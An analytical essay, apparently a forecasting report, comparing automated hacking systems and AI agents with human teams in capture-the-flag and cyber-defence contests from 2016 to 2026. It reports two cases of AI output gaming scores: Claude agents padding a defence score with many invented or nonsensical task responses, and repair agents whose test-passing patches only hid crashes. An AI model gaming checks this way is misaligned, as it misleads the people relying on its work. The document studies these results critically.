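| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 | 210 | 6 |

Only two of the seven systems scored higher than an idle entrant would have. Mechanical Phish captured more than twice as many flags as Mayhem but still scored below the idle entrant, mainly because of its repairs.

Fuzyll's round-by-round scores also show how Mayhem won despite its breakdown. After round 37 it was 11,927 points ahead of the idle entrant. In the remaining 58 rounds it earned roughly as much as that entrant and never outscored it. From round 71 to round 94 the two scores are identical, which may be why Fuzyll dates the failure later than others do. Mayhem's early lead was enough to win because its rivals were not doing much better than the idle entrant.

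Both estimates for the idle entrant may be too high. An exploit that failed against every repaired copy of a program might have worked against an unrepaired one, and the score data would not show this. Team Shellphish doubted this happened often, since Mayhem had repaired so few programs.

The machines showed some skill despite this result. Doing nothing scores well only when opponents rarely break in, so Fuzyll blamed the difficulty of the task and not the design of the game. Mechanical Phish found a version of Crackaddr, a notorious flaw that Mike Walker said researchers' tools could not find as recently as 2015, even in a drastically shortened program. DARPA (2016) described the contest's main goal as a "clear proof of principle", and the machines provided one. But Mayhem's final score was only 4% above that of an idle entrant, so it is a poor measure of how good Mayhem was at hacking.

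### Mayhem against 14 human teams

The DEF CON final ran over three days. Mayhem finished with 72,047 points, less than 2% behind the 14th-place team, which had 73,368. The winner, PPP, had 113,555. Judging by these scores, Mayhem seems to have been nearly on par with at least one of the world's best teams.

Part of a raw score may be points that an entrant would have received for doing nothing. Those points do not reflect skill, and they make the teams look closer than they were. The final table does not show how many such points the DEF CON game gave out, but some hypothetical figures show how much it matters:

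| Points for doing nothing | Mayhem's points above that | 14th place's points above that | PPP's points above that | Mayhem as a share of 14th place | Mayhem as a share of PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72,047 | 73,368 | 113,555 | 98% | 63% |
| 60,000 | 12,047 | 13,368 | 53,555 | 90% | 22% |
| 70,000 | 2,047 | 3,368 | 43,555 | 61% | 5% |

An idle entrant might even have beaten Mayhem, as it would have beaten five of the machines the day before.

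Mayhem also looks strongest when compared with the 14th-place team. It finished 41,508 points behind PPP, about 31 times its gap to 14th place. A forecast of when machines will beat the best people has to start from the gap to PPP.

Even the final order at the bottom of the table is uncertain. LegitBS had told some teams that a submitted exploit would run again in later rounds, but during the event it did not. The organisers re-ran the game afterwards to correct this and published the corrected scores. But the re-run could not change the decisions teams had made while the fault was present, and those decisions could easily account for a difference of 1,321 points.

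### Technical faults and a machine-friendly game

Mayhem's developers reasonably complain that the DEF CON records of network traffic had the sender and receiver the wrong way round. Players could study these records to see how others were attacking them, which is often the quickest way to find a flaw. Human players noticed the mistake and swapped the two back, but Mayhem had no way to recognise it. Rebert told Vamosi that he spent a night fixing the problem. Mayhem then found a few more crashes.

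The mistake was possible because DARPA's organisers, worried about leaks, had not let DEF CON use the software that ran their own contest. LegitBS had to write a compatible version and had little chance to test it with Mayhem. Ned, who worked on Mayhem and also played for PPP, said he still did not know how the machine would have done without these problems.

Rebert's repair also means that Mayhem had some human help. DEF CON had loosened the rules to let a few people look after the machine. According to the players' accounts, these people fixed its connection to the game but did not solve the problems for it, so it is still fair to credit the result mostly to the machine.

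The choice of programs also put Mayhem at a disadvantage. Tyler, PPP's captain, who had also worked on Mayhem, remembered the all-machine final as having around a hundred programs of easy to moderate difficulty. DEF CON had a dozen at most, all very hard. A machine's great strength in 2016 was that it could examine many programs at once, which helped little when there were so few. The match was a fair test of whether Mayhem could win at DEF CON, but it is weaker evidence of how useful Mayhem would be for searching a lot of ordinary software.

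The game's format, however, helped Mayhem enormously. In earlier years, teams did not know for certain what kind of computer the final would use, so anyone who built specialised tools risked wasting the work. In 2016 DEF CON adopted DECREE so that a machine could take part. Fuzyll had warned the previous summer, in *CTF is Dead, Long Live CTF*, that this would turn the final into a test of each team's tools. For 2017, LegitBS planned a custom processor and operating system, which would have made most existing tools useless. Mayhem could not have played that game without a lot of new work by its developers.

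The human teams also earned some of their points with repairs copied from Mayhem. Every repair was public, but copying a rival's risked installing a hidden back door. PPP trusted Mayhem's repairs not to contain one, so it sometimes copied them, and Tyler saw other teams do the same. Mayhem also beat PPP to at least one exploit. George Hotz, a well-known hacker on PPP, had found the flaw but thought it would be tedious to exploit, and he was still working on it when Mayhem's attack arrived.

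Without the faults in the traffic records, Mayhem might well have finished 13th or 14th, but it would still have been far behind PPP. In an ordinary DEF CON final, without DECREE, it would probably have scored almost nothing from attacks. The match is good evidence that a machine could compete for a while with the weaker finalists in a game adapted to machines.

### An "AlphaGo incident"

Brumley called Mayhem "competitive" and pointed out that it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. Rebert was more modest, saying that Mayhem "didn't do so well" and that its main achievement was not being last all the time.

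Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drew a much bolder conclusion, calling Mayhem's performance the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity". The phrase appears in Cary's *Robot Hacking Games* (2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that has the same title as Schneier's later essay. According to Cary, Mayhem was ahead of two of the 14 teams early on but finished behind all 14.

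Xu's comparison misdescribes the result. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol under the normal rules of Go, while Mayhem lost to every human team under rules that suited it. MoGo's wins with handicap stones are a closer match because the rules helped MoGo too, but Mayhem still lost.

In 2017 Xu argued that China should speed up work on machines that attack and defend networks, and the government soon included the idea in its plans. Even a mistaken reading of one contest can therefore affect the pace of progress if it persuades a government to spend money. Forecasts based only on past results will miss this effect.

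### Contests without people after 2016

According to Cary, DARPA never planned a second Cyber Grand Challenge, because it uses these contests to test a field at one point in time and encourage new work. It moved the research into separate programmes afterwards. Team Shellphish had expected no second contest, noting that DARPA repeated its driverless car contest after nobody won the first, whereas the hacking contest produced a winner straight away.

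China did create a series, starting with the Robot Hacking Games in Wuhan in late 2017, which had 22 teams, three of them from abroad. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, won, beating a former Cyber Grand Challenge finalist. One Chinese team, which did not win, reportedly just entered code that an American contestant had published. China had held at least seven of these contests by 2021, when the Zongheng Cup added teams of people and machines.

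The Chinese contests may have helped their entrants improve, as the annual tournaments did in chess. Cary records who ran and won them but gives no results against human teams or on a fixed set of problems, so a forecaster cannot tell from this record how quickly the machines were improving. Cary also found that by 2021, five years after the supposed AlphaGo moment, organisations were using the technology mainly to discover flaws. They did not trust it to repair software automatically, and most exploits still needed human work.

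### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to machine-only contests with the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants could now use language models. The targets were real open-source projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark, into which the organisers had planted flaws. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, contrasts these targets with the "contrived computer architecture" of the 2016 contest.

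The new contest tested a narrower range of skills, though. The systems did not attack one another. They scored points for finding an input that triggered a flaw, more points for repairing it, and additional points for checking bug reports and matching related findings. A crash was enough to prove a flaw, whereas in the 2016 final a machine had to show that it could take control of the program or steal data from it.

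Seven systems reached the final in 2025 and ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credits, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study based on the contest's records and the teams' code. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.

The organisers' slides for the final, Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, report that the systems found 77% of the planted flaws, and press reports such as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* repeated the number. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86%. The systems found 54 flaws in both versions, but the organisers corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63.

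| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

DARPA's text mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems found. The 43 repaired flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems found. The systems in the semifinal also repaired 68% of the flaws they found, so DARPA's wording wrongly implies that the repair rate did not improve.

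The figures of 25% and 68% are comparable because both are shares of all planted flaws. Most of the improvement came from finding more flaws. The share of flaws found rose by a factor of 2.3, while the share of found flaws that the systems repaired rose by a factor of less than 1.2.

### How much of the improvement was progress

The semifinal and final were very different tests, so the rise from 37% to 86% is not a reliable measure of a year's progress in automated hacking. The semifinal used five projects, and the scored part of the final used 24. In the semifinal, a system could get credit for a repair only if it had also triggered the flaw itself, but the final dropped this condition. The final also used a standard set-up for automated testing, which saved the teams a lot of engineering. Each team had $50,000 of language-model credits in the final, compared with $5,000 in the semifinal.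 In two-thirds of the final's scored challenges, the systems only had to look for flaws in a specific change to the code, which is easier than searching a whole project.

Older methods could also find many of the flaws in the final. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without any language model, on all 63 and found 34. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The contestants found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and for 15 of these they knew which change to examine. Language models probably account for most of those 22, but not for the whole 86%.

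The 86% also pools the results of seven systems, and no single system did that well. Many of them failed for the same sort of reason as Mayhem did in 2016. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space, and the second- and third-placed systems stopped scoring around when it came up or soon after. Another system ran out of memory early and never recovered. A system that used ordinary methods and kept running throughout could have finished in the top three.

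Some repairs that pass automatic tests are also wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried two general-purpose repair agents on the same flaws and had experts check the results by hand. Of the repairs that passed every automatic test, 38% to 46% were faulty. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects. These finds are hard to dismiss as a product of the contest's design, because they were useful to the people who maintain the software. The language models used in the final are also well behind those of December 2026, so its results underestimate what such systems could do now. But no human team attempted the same tasks under the same conditions, so AIxCC cannot show how close machines were to experts.

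### One match and the rate of progress

The match at DEF CON is still the only one of these contests that directly compared an autonomous machine with the best human teams, and its result is consistent with almost any rate of improvement. The result reminded Xu of AlphaGo. Fuzyll concluded from the all-machine final, held the day before, that the systems had a long way to go before they could take his job.

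A rematch in 2017 would have given only a rough estimate of the rate of progress. Suppose that a single match measures a machine's strength relative to people with a standard error of 200 Elo points, which is optimistic for a contest with so many technical problems. The difference between two matches then has a standard error of about 283 points. With matches a year apart, the estimated rate of progress is uncertain by about 283 points a year, whereas chess programs gained only about 50 points a year. With matches eight years apart, the uncertainty is about 35 points a year, and with ten annual matches it is about 22.

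This calculation assumes steady progress and an unchanged game, but neither assumption held for hacking. DEF CON planned to abandon the machine-friendly format after one year, and the AI agents that entered contests in 2025 worked differently from Mayhem.

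## AI agents in live hacking contests, 2025 and 2026

Mayhem's developers had to program each of its abilities separately, and DEF CON adapted its game so the machine could play. By 2025 an AI agent could enter an ordinary contest with far less preparation. In March of that year, the research group Palisade entered one using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with instructions to solve hacking puzzles, and finished 21st of 403 registered teams.

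Agents have since competed against high-school students, technology companies and some of the world's best teams. Their results range from 19 of 20 problems solved to none, so an agent's ranking means little unless we know how hard the contest was. Most accounts of these contests come from the companies and researchers who built or ran the agents.

### Two contests a week apart

Claude Code placed 21st in AI vs Humans, the contest that Shapira describes. Palisade and Hack The Box ran it in the jeopardy format over 48 hours. The 20 problems covered cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Players could solve all of them on their own computers. Petrov and Volkov (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that Palisade chose the difficulty so that one of its earlier agents would solve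 about half.

Four of the seven agents solved 19 problems, another solved 18, and the other two solved 14 each. All seven were autonomous entrants, which receive no human help on the problems once play begins. The four that solved 19 came 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd, with ties broken by speed. The team behind CAI, which came 20th, had spent about 500 hours developing it, while the maker of the agent in 33rd place spent 17 hours adapting existing tools. Since both agents solved 19, the problems were too easy to show how much the extra work had helped.

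All of the agents failed to solve one particular problem. Anthropic, which also entered the contest, reports that about 14% of the human teams solved it. That is about 21 of the 152 human teams that solved at least one problem. This is close to the 19 that finished ahead of CAI, so the problem probably accounts for most of the gap between CAI and first place. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) suggests that solving it may have required examining the program while it was running, or that the program's code was unusually well disguised.

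A week later, CAI and three of Palisade's agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box contest. Of the 8,129 registered teams, 3,994 solved at least one problem. CAI solved 20 of the 62 problems and came 859th. Claude Code, which had solved 95% of the problems the week before, solved 5 and came 2,496th. About two-thirds of the problems required players to connect to outside machines. Palisade had not designed its set-up to do that, so a forecast based only on this second contest would have badly underestimated the model.

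Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people need for it. They found that agents could solve about half of the problems that took a median participant an hour. This estimate could be too high, because people's times were measured from opening a problem to submitting the answer, including any breaks, so an hour probably overstates the work involved. It could also be too low, because CAI's makers stopped it after three hours, and it may never have tried some of the problems it failed to solve.

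### Claude and GPT-5 in easier and harder contests

Anthropic entered Claude in five jeopardy contests between March and June 2025. Its account does not include the version used. The version may have changed over those months, but the worst results came in the middle of the series, so newer models cannot explain the pattern of results.

Claude did best in the easier contests. At PicoCTF, which is for high-school students but includes some expert-level problems, it solved 32 of the contest's 41 problems and came 297th out of 10,460 teams. At AI vs Humans it solved 19 of 20 and came 30th out of 161 by Anthropic's count. In April it entered PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests of the year, and solved nothing in either. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so a score of zero does not show how far Claude was from solving its first problem.

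About 180 invited teams from technology companies, with up to five people each, competed in the Airbnb contest in June. Claude solved 13 of the 30 problems within an hour, which put it in 4th place. Over the next two days it solved only two more, because the rest were too hard for it, and dropped to 39th.

Human help did not always improve Claude's results. At AI vs Humans, an Anthropic researcher started the agent 32 minutes late because he was moving into a new apartment, and he went back to moving while it played. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd if he had started it on time. At PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher copied problems into a chat window and discussed them with it. It did better once it could use a standard set of hacking tools directly.

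GPT-5 did much better than Claude in hard contests later in 2025. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *GPT-5 at CTFs* that the model came 25th among the 368 teams that solved at least one problem in the qualifier for ASIS CTF, one of the highest-rated jeopardy contests of the year. It was in the top three for a third of the contest. It also came 49th out of 474 at corCTF and 43rd out of 518 in the qualifier for snakeCTF. It reached these places with surprisingly few solutions, only ten across the three contests.

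GPT-5 competed with some human help. Palisade's staff either pasted problems into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. When one of ChatGPT's solutions failed, they showed it the error message, and it corrected the mistake. This help required no hacking skill, and an agent with the right tools could have run the code and read the error itself. It is reasonable to credit GPT-5 with the solutions, but the result is weaker evidence that it could have managed a whole contest alone.

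Some of the apparent progress since Claude's two scores of zero in April comes from the choice of contest, and some from the use of a different company's model. ASIS was easier to score in than PlaidCTF. Of the 715 teams registered for ASIS, 49% solved nothing, compared with about 70% at PlaidCTF. The results therefore don't establish that AI reached the elite level within months.

### What happened after CAI's fast starts

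The most ambitious claims about 2025 come from Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes CAI. Its Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call jeopardy contests "a solved game" for well-designed agents. They rely heavily on the places CAI held early in each contest:

| Contest in 2025 | Highest place | Final place | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 6th | 20th or 21st | 3 hours |
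| Cyber Apocalypse | 22nd | 859th | 3 hours |
| Dragos OT CTF | 1st | 6th | 24 hours |
| Pointer Overflow | 14th | 21st | 24 hours |

CAI fell far in the rankings in the first two contests because the company switched it off while other teams kept playing. Its rank after three hours shows that it was fast, but not how it would have done against teams that had days to work on the hardest problems.

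The Dragos contest is more informative. It lasted 48 hours, had more than 1,200 teams and tested the security of industrial control systems. CAI led after seven to eight hours and finished sixth, with 32 of 34 problems solved. The company paused it after 24 hours, but it had solved nothing since shortly after hour 20, so the pause probably made little difference. It finished 1,000 points behind the winner, the value of one of its two unsolved problems. No team solved the other. This is a strong result, much closer to first place than Mayhem ever came.

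Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues add that CAI scored its first 10,000 points 37% faster than the average rate of the top five human teams. One very slow starter pulled that average down, and without that team CAI's lead is 18%. CAI was only 3% faster than the quickest human team, which reached 10,000 points about ten minutes later.

At Pointer Overflow, a contest lasting about two months, CAI joined on day 51 and solved 44 problems in its first 8.5 hours. In the remaining 15.5 hours that it ran, it solved 14 more, leaving more than a quarter of the problems unsolved. Its rate fell from about five problems an hour to less than one. The company estimates that CAI would have solved everything in about two more days. That estimate assumes the remaining problems were no harder than the last ones it had solved, which seems unlikely given how much it had slowed.

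The paper also treats CAI's results in March 2025 as evidence of rapid improvement, because CAI captured 19 flags in three hours at AI vs Humans and 30 in three hours at Cyber Apocalypse. But some problems at Cyber Apocalypse had several flags, and CAI's 30 flags came from 20 problems, compared with 19 problems at AI vs Humans. The two contests also differed in difficulty.

CAI's software lets people step in and direct it, so its results outside Palisade's contest may include human help. CAI also won the NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ranked it only against other AI teams.

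### The easier contests of 2026

By spring 2026, AI could solve nearly every problem in some contests that had been difficult a year before. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) compares BSidesSF in 2025 and 2026 from the perspective of a player who came 5th in 2025 competing alone. In 2026, when 16 teams tied for first, at least 25 teams solved each problem. The player estimates that they would have come about 75th without AI.

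The ten best teams had fully automated their solving and finished most problems within minutes of release. According to Include Security, Claude Code and Codex could solve everything except a few problems that involved searching for public information, including kinds of problems that almost certainly no team would have solved in 2025. The top teams do not count as autonomous entrants, because people had set up the systems and could work on whatever the agents missed. But the agents missed so few problems that an autonomous entrant would probably have done well too.

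Other players noticed the same change. In the essay *ritsec 2026*, sylvie, one of that contest's organisers, recalls that many players in the 2026 DiceCTF qualifier thought it had become impossible to place well without AI. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but the players had no obvious reason to exaggerate what AI can do.

In *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, the developer Qiushi reports that a group of unattended agents using Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet solved 40 of 44 problems in 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026 and came 20th out of 362 teams. One agent chose which problems to attempt and when to give up, and another worked on the solutions.

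In March 2026 the start-up Tenzai announced that its agent had placed in the top 1% of players in global hacking competitions. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) shows that the figure combines results from six websites that host hacking problems, not from a contest in which everyone started together. Many players on such sites try a few problems and leave, so an agent can outrank most of them by attempting more problems. Published solutions may also have been in the model's training data, although Tenzai says that some of the sites restrict access to them.

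Tenzai's chief executive, Pavel Gurvich, said the agent was better than about 99% of players, or more than 125,000 people. Even if that is right, around 1,260 people would still be ahead of it, and Gurvich acknowledged that "a small group of exceptional hackers" was still better than AI. An agent had also reached the top 1% before, when CAI's sixth place at Dragos put it in the top 0.5%.

### The Codegate final

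In July 2026, an agent competed against a much stronger field in the final of Codegate, a contest in Seoul. The qualifying round drew 3,333 people from 88 countries, and 20 teams from eight countries reached the general final. KAIST, a South Korean science university, built the agent with the forum that runs Codegate. The agent entered as a guest, without having to qualify. It finished 18th, according to 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, a ZDNet Korea report that takes the result from the organisers. The Japanese team BunkyoWesterns won.

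The jeopardy-format contest lasted 24 hours, and the agent worked without human intervention. After an hour it was 18th, with 750 points. By early afternoon it had climbed to 7th, as 김 (2026) reported from the venue in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*. A representative of the company running the event warned that many teams had solved problems but had not yet submitted the answers. The agent's 7th place was therefore partly due to these delays, and some of its later fall came from people submitting answers they already had.

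The KAIST agent's 18th place out of 21 may be a better result than GPT-5's 25th out of 368 at ASIS. All three teams below the KAIST agent had qualified for an elite final, while most of the teams below GPT-5 would have had no chance of reaching one. The KAIST agent also came second in Codegate's junior division, where 20 finalists under the age of 19 competed individually for 12 hours. Its rank thus varied widely on the same day, depending on which people it faced.

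The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how far the agent was behind the human teams. The agent finished ahead of 3 of the 20 teams, a score of 0.15. A player with that expected score is about 300 points weaker than its opponents, so the agent was perhaps 300 points behind a typical finalist and further behind the winner. An estimate from one contest is very imprecise. If the agent had beaten only one team, the estimate would be about 510 points, and if it had beaten six, about 150.

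Some of the agent's opponents also used AI. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that the strategy of combining several AI models decided who won. The agent, working alone, therefore placed 18th in a field that included people assisted by AI. It would probably have ranked higher if those people had not used AI, though how much higher is unknown.

김's reports do not name the agent's underlying model, and a university's agent may not have used the strongest model available in July 2026, or used it well. Palisade's experience at Cyber Apocalypse shows how much of a model's ability a poor set-up can hide.

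### Claude as a defender

Anthropic also entered Claude in contests where it had to protect a network. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students keep a company's computers running while experienced professionals attack them. Claude came 10th out of 28 in a qualifier for the western region in February 2025, and 6th out of 9 in the regional final that March.

The next year's regional final gives a rare comparison within one series. A team of 30 to 40 Claude agents came 5th out of 9 in March 2026, according to *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026), an account by one of the volunteer attackers. In April, Anthropic entered up to 32 agents in the national final against ten teams of eight students that had each won a regional contest. *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that the agents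 came 7th out of 11 with little help from Anthropic's staff. As at Codegate, the lower place may be the better performance, because the agents finished ahead of four regional winners.

These places are a poor measure of hacking skill because much of the score rewards other work. Teams earn points for keeping services running and completing business tasks, and lose points when attackers break in. At the 2026 regional, the agents did worse than most of the students at keeping services running and limiting the damage from attacks. They still finished fifth, in large part because they submitted so many responses to the business tasks (more than all the other teams combined, qweary believes). The judges found more than half of those responses nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

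Defence also requires more reliability than attack, because a single missed flaw may be enough for an attacker to get in. If a network has 20 flaws and an agent has a 90% chance of finding each one, the agent has only about a 12% chance of finding all 20, but is almost certain to find at least one. An agent could therefore be a dangerous attacker and still finish in the lower half of a defence contest.

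Anthropic's report on the 2025 regional describes a server that displayed an animated aquarium whenever somebody logged in. The animation filled up the text that Claude could process at one time, and when the system summarised that text, Claude lost track of its attempt to log in and never got into the server. This weakness matters more in defence because a defender has to protect every machine, while an attacker can move on to another one.

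The teams also faced different conditions. In the 2025 qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they did the students. In both regional finals, Claude did not have to defend physical devices such as cameras. In the 2026 national final, two attackers who relied heavily on their own AI agents targeted the Anthropic team, while their colleagues attacked the students. Some defensive skills carry over to attack, since a defender has to understand how intruders get in, but a team that ranks in the middle in defence could still be either strong or weak in attack.

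### DEF CON 34 and the months after it

DEF CON offers the clearest comparison with Mayhem, but no autonomous entrant has a known result in its main contest in 2026. The qualifier, held from 22 to 24 May, had 686 teams. Its rules allowed AI help as long as people led the work, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), an account by members of a Brazilian team that came 28th. The team's agents tried many interpretations of a radio signal in one problem and found nothing, but in another problem an agent worked out a missing timestamp that the team needed to finish.

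GPT-5's result at ASIS suggests how hard it would have been for an agent to qualify for the 2025 DEF CON final. GPT-5 placed 25th, in the top 7%, which would be about 47th in a field of 686. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) reports that the final had only 12 teams, so an agent with the same relative standing would have fallen well short of qualifying, even if the teams in the DEF CON qualifier were no stronger than those at ASIS.

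Blue Water won the 2026 final in August with 578,103 points, 27% more than the runner-up. Georgia Tech, whose students and researchers were part of the team, does not mention an autonomous entrant in its account of the final. A joint team that included PPP had won the previous four finals but did not play in this one because it was organising the event. Some of the problems it set used a custom computer architecture and a programming language made of bird emoji. Nobody has published a test of how well current agents would cope with unfamiliar designs like these.

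Other contests at DEF CON 34 do not show how AI agents compare with human experts. In HalCTF, competitors built agents that had to find and exploit flaws without help. Every agent used the same central model service, according to the organisers' description (AI Village, *HalCTF*), which makes it a fair contest between agent designs. But no people attempted the problems by hand, so even a perfect score would not provide a comparison with experts. In the car-hacking contest, a company team that combined AI with human judgement won against 83 teams, according to the company's own press release (AUTOCRYPT, 2026).

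Contests since then have also mixed people and machines. In the final of the South Korean science ministry's 2026 AI hacking-defence contest, 40 teams used four Korean AI models, and one hidden task required them to build an agent that could solve security problems by itself. The ministry presented the awards on 2 December, and the winning teams were all groups of people (안, 2026, *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*).

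As of early December 2026, no autonomous agent is known to have beaten the best human teams in a contest. The KAIST agent's 18th place is the most recent known result against a field that strong.

### How quickly the results changed

The jeopardy results below are in date order as far as the accounts allow. "Active" teams are those that solved at least one problem.

| Date | Contest | Entrant | Human help on problems | Solved | Place | Source |
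|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | PicoCTF | Claude | Some | 32 of 41 | 297th of 6,533 active | Anthropic, developer |
| March 2025 | AI vs Humans | CAI | None | 19 of 20 | 20th of 158 active | Petrov and Volkov, organisers |
| March 2025 | Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | Unknown | 20 of 62 | 859th of 3,994 active | Petrov and Volkov, organisers |
| April 2025 | PlaidCTF | Claude | Unknown | 0 | None | Anthropic, developer |
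| April 2025 | DEF CON qualifier | Claude | Unknown | 0 | None | Anthropic, developer |
| June 2025 | Airbnb | Claude | Unknown | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 | Anthropic, developer |
| Later in 2025 | ASIS qualifier | GPT-5 | Pasted problems and errors | Part of 10 over three contests | 25th of 368 active | Reworr and colleagues, who ran the model |
| 2025 | Dragos | CAI | Unknown | 32 of 34 | 6th of over 1,200 | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, vendor |
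| November 2025 | Pointer Overflow | CAI | Unknown | 58 | 21st of 635 | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, vendor |
| 2026 | BearcatCTF | Claude Opus and Sonnet | None | 40 of 44 | 20th of 362 | Qiushi, developer |
| July 2026 | Codegate final | KAIST agent | None | Unknown | 18th of 21 | 김, from the organisers |

The table does not give a single rate of progress because the contests, agents and models change from row to row. Developers also choose which results to publish, so the successes in the table may be unrepresentative. Anthropic reported its two scores of zero, but a start-up with a product to sell has less reason to report failures.

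Comparing the same contest from one year to the next removes some of these problems. BSidesSF became much easier for teams with AI between 2025 and 2026. Teams also did better in Hack The Box's annual benchmark contest, where two solved every problem in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026, according to Help Net Security. The median solution came 13.8 hours into the contest in 2026, down from 26 hours in 2024. But the organisers changed the problems between years, and accounts registered as AI agents submitted only 4.2% of the flags in 2026. People may also have used AI through their own accounts, so we can't tell from that share how much of the change came from AI.

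Claude's rank in the defence contest barely changed, moving from 6th to 5th in the western regional. This understates its progress if the students improved too, and in 2026 Anthropic gave each student team $100 of credit to use Claude. A machine can become much more capable without rising in the rankings when its opponents also have access to better models.

None of the hardest jeopardy contests has results for an autonomous agent in two different years. The nearest comparison is between Claude's scores of zero at PlaidCTF and in the DEF CON qualifier in April 2025 and the KAIST agent's place ahead of three Codegate finalists 15 months later. The Codegate problems may have been easier, and the two agents had different makers. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, because the number of problems AI solved at BSidesSF also rose greatly over roughly the same period. Agents had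 probably improved a great deal at hard problems by July 2026, but they were still well short of the best teams.

How they would do now is harder to say. Kovacs reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK institute's hardest cyber range, but they have no known results in a contest against people. At BSidesSF, an expert without AI fell from 5th place to an estimated 75th in a single year, so the Codegate result could be considerably different now, more than four months after the final.

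## What a hacking scoreboard measures

Places in different capture-the-flag (CTF) contests can't be compared the way chess ratings can. A chess player rated 2500 this year is probably about as strong as one rated 2500 last year, because the rules stay the same and the two have played many of the same opponents. A machine may come 20th in a CTF because the other teams were weak, because the problems were so easy that speed decided the order, or because the problems happened to suit it. It may also have played against human teams running the same AI model.

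### The strength of the field

Suppose a machine with an Elo rating of 2000 enters an open contest against 150 teams, 15 of them rated 2300 and 135 rated 1500. Under the Elo formula, each strong team has an 85% chance of finishing ahead of the machine and each weak team about 5%. About 20 teams should finish ahead, which puts the machine 21st. It then enters a final against 20 teams that are all rated 2300. About 17 should finish ahead, which puts it 18th. The machine has moved up three places but dropped from the top 14% of the field to the bottom fifth, even though its rating is the same.

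An agent's rank depends partly on the strength of its human opponents, as two results from 2026 illustrate. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the 17 new problems of a 24-hour university contest. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 problems and would have come second among the human teams. In July, KAIST's agent came 18th out of 21 in the Codegate final. The lower rank reflects stronger opponents rather than worse agents. Of the 41 university players surveyed, 17 had never played in a CTF, while the Codegate finalists had come through a qualifier with thousands of entrants.

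A forecaster can try to correct for the strength of the field, as chess ratings do, by giving more credit for results against strong opponents. The estimate that KAIST's agent was about 300 points behind a typical finalist is one such correction. But it is hard to track each team's strength because the teams keep changing. Blue Water, which won the 2026 DEF CON final, combined members of six teams, according to Georgia Tech. One of the six was BunkyoWesterns, which had won the Codegate final the month before. Team sizes also vary greatly. About 73 people took part in CloudLabs UFSCar's joint team at the DEF CON qualifier, while teams at the Airbnb contest had at most five.

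### When everyone finishes

The clearest record of a contest that became too easy comes from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's annual student contest. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of its data in *Skill or Shortcut?*. The middle column below covers the teams ranked 6th to 50th.

| Year | Hard problems solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place |
|---|---|---|
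| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

In 2026 the top fifty teams all solved every problem, so only their finishing times separated them. One team finished the ten-day contest in under eight hours. The median first solution to a hard problem came 5 minutes after the start, compared with around 40 minutes in each of the two previous years.

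Ranking by time favours machines because a team can run many copies of an agent at once. Suppose a contest has 40 problems and a person needs two hours for each. A team of eight people would need ten hours. Forty copies of an agent, each working on its own problem, would finish first even if each took nine hours, more than four times as long as a person. If the organisers add one problem that only the people can solve, the people win instead.

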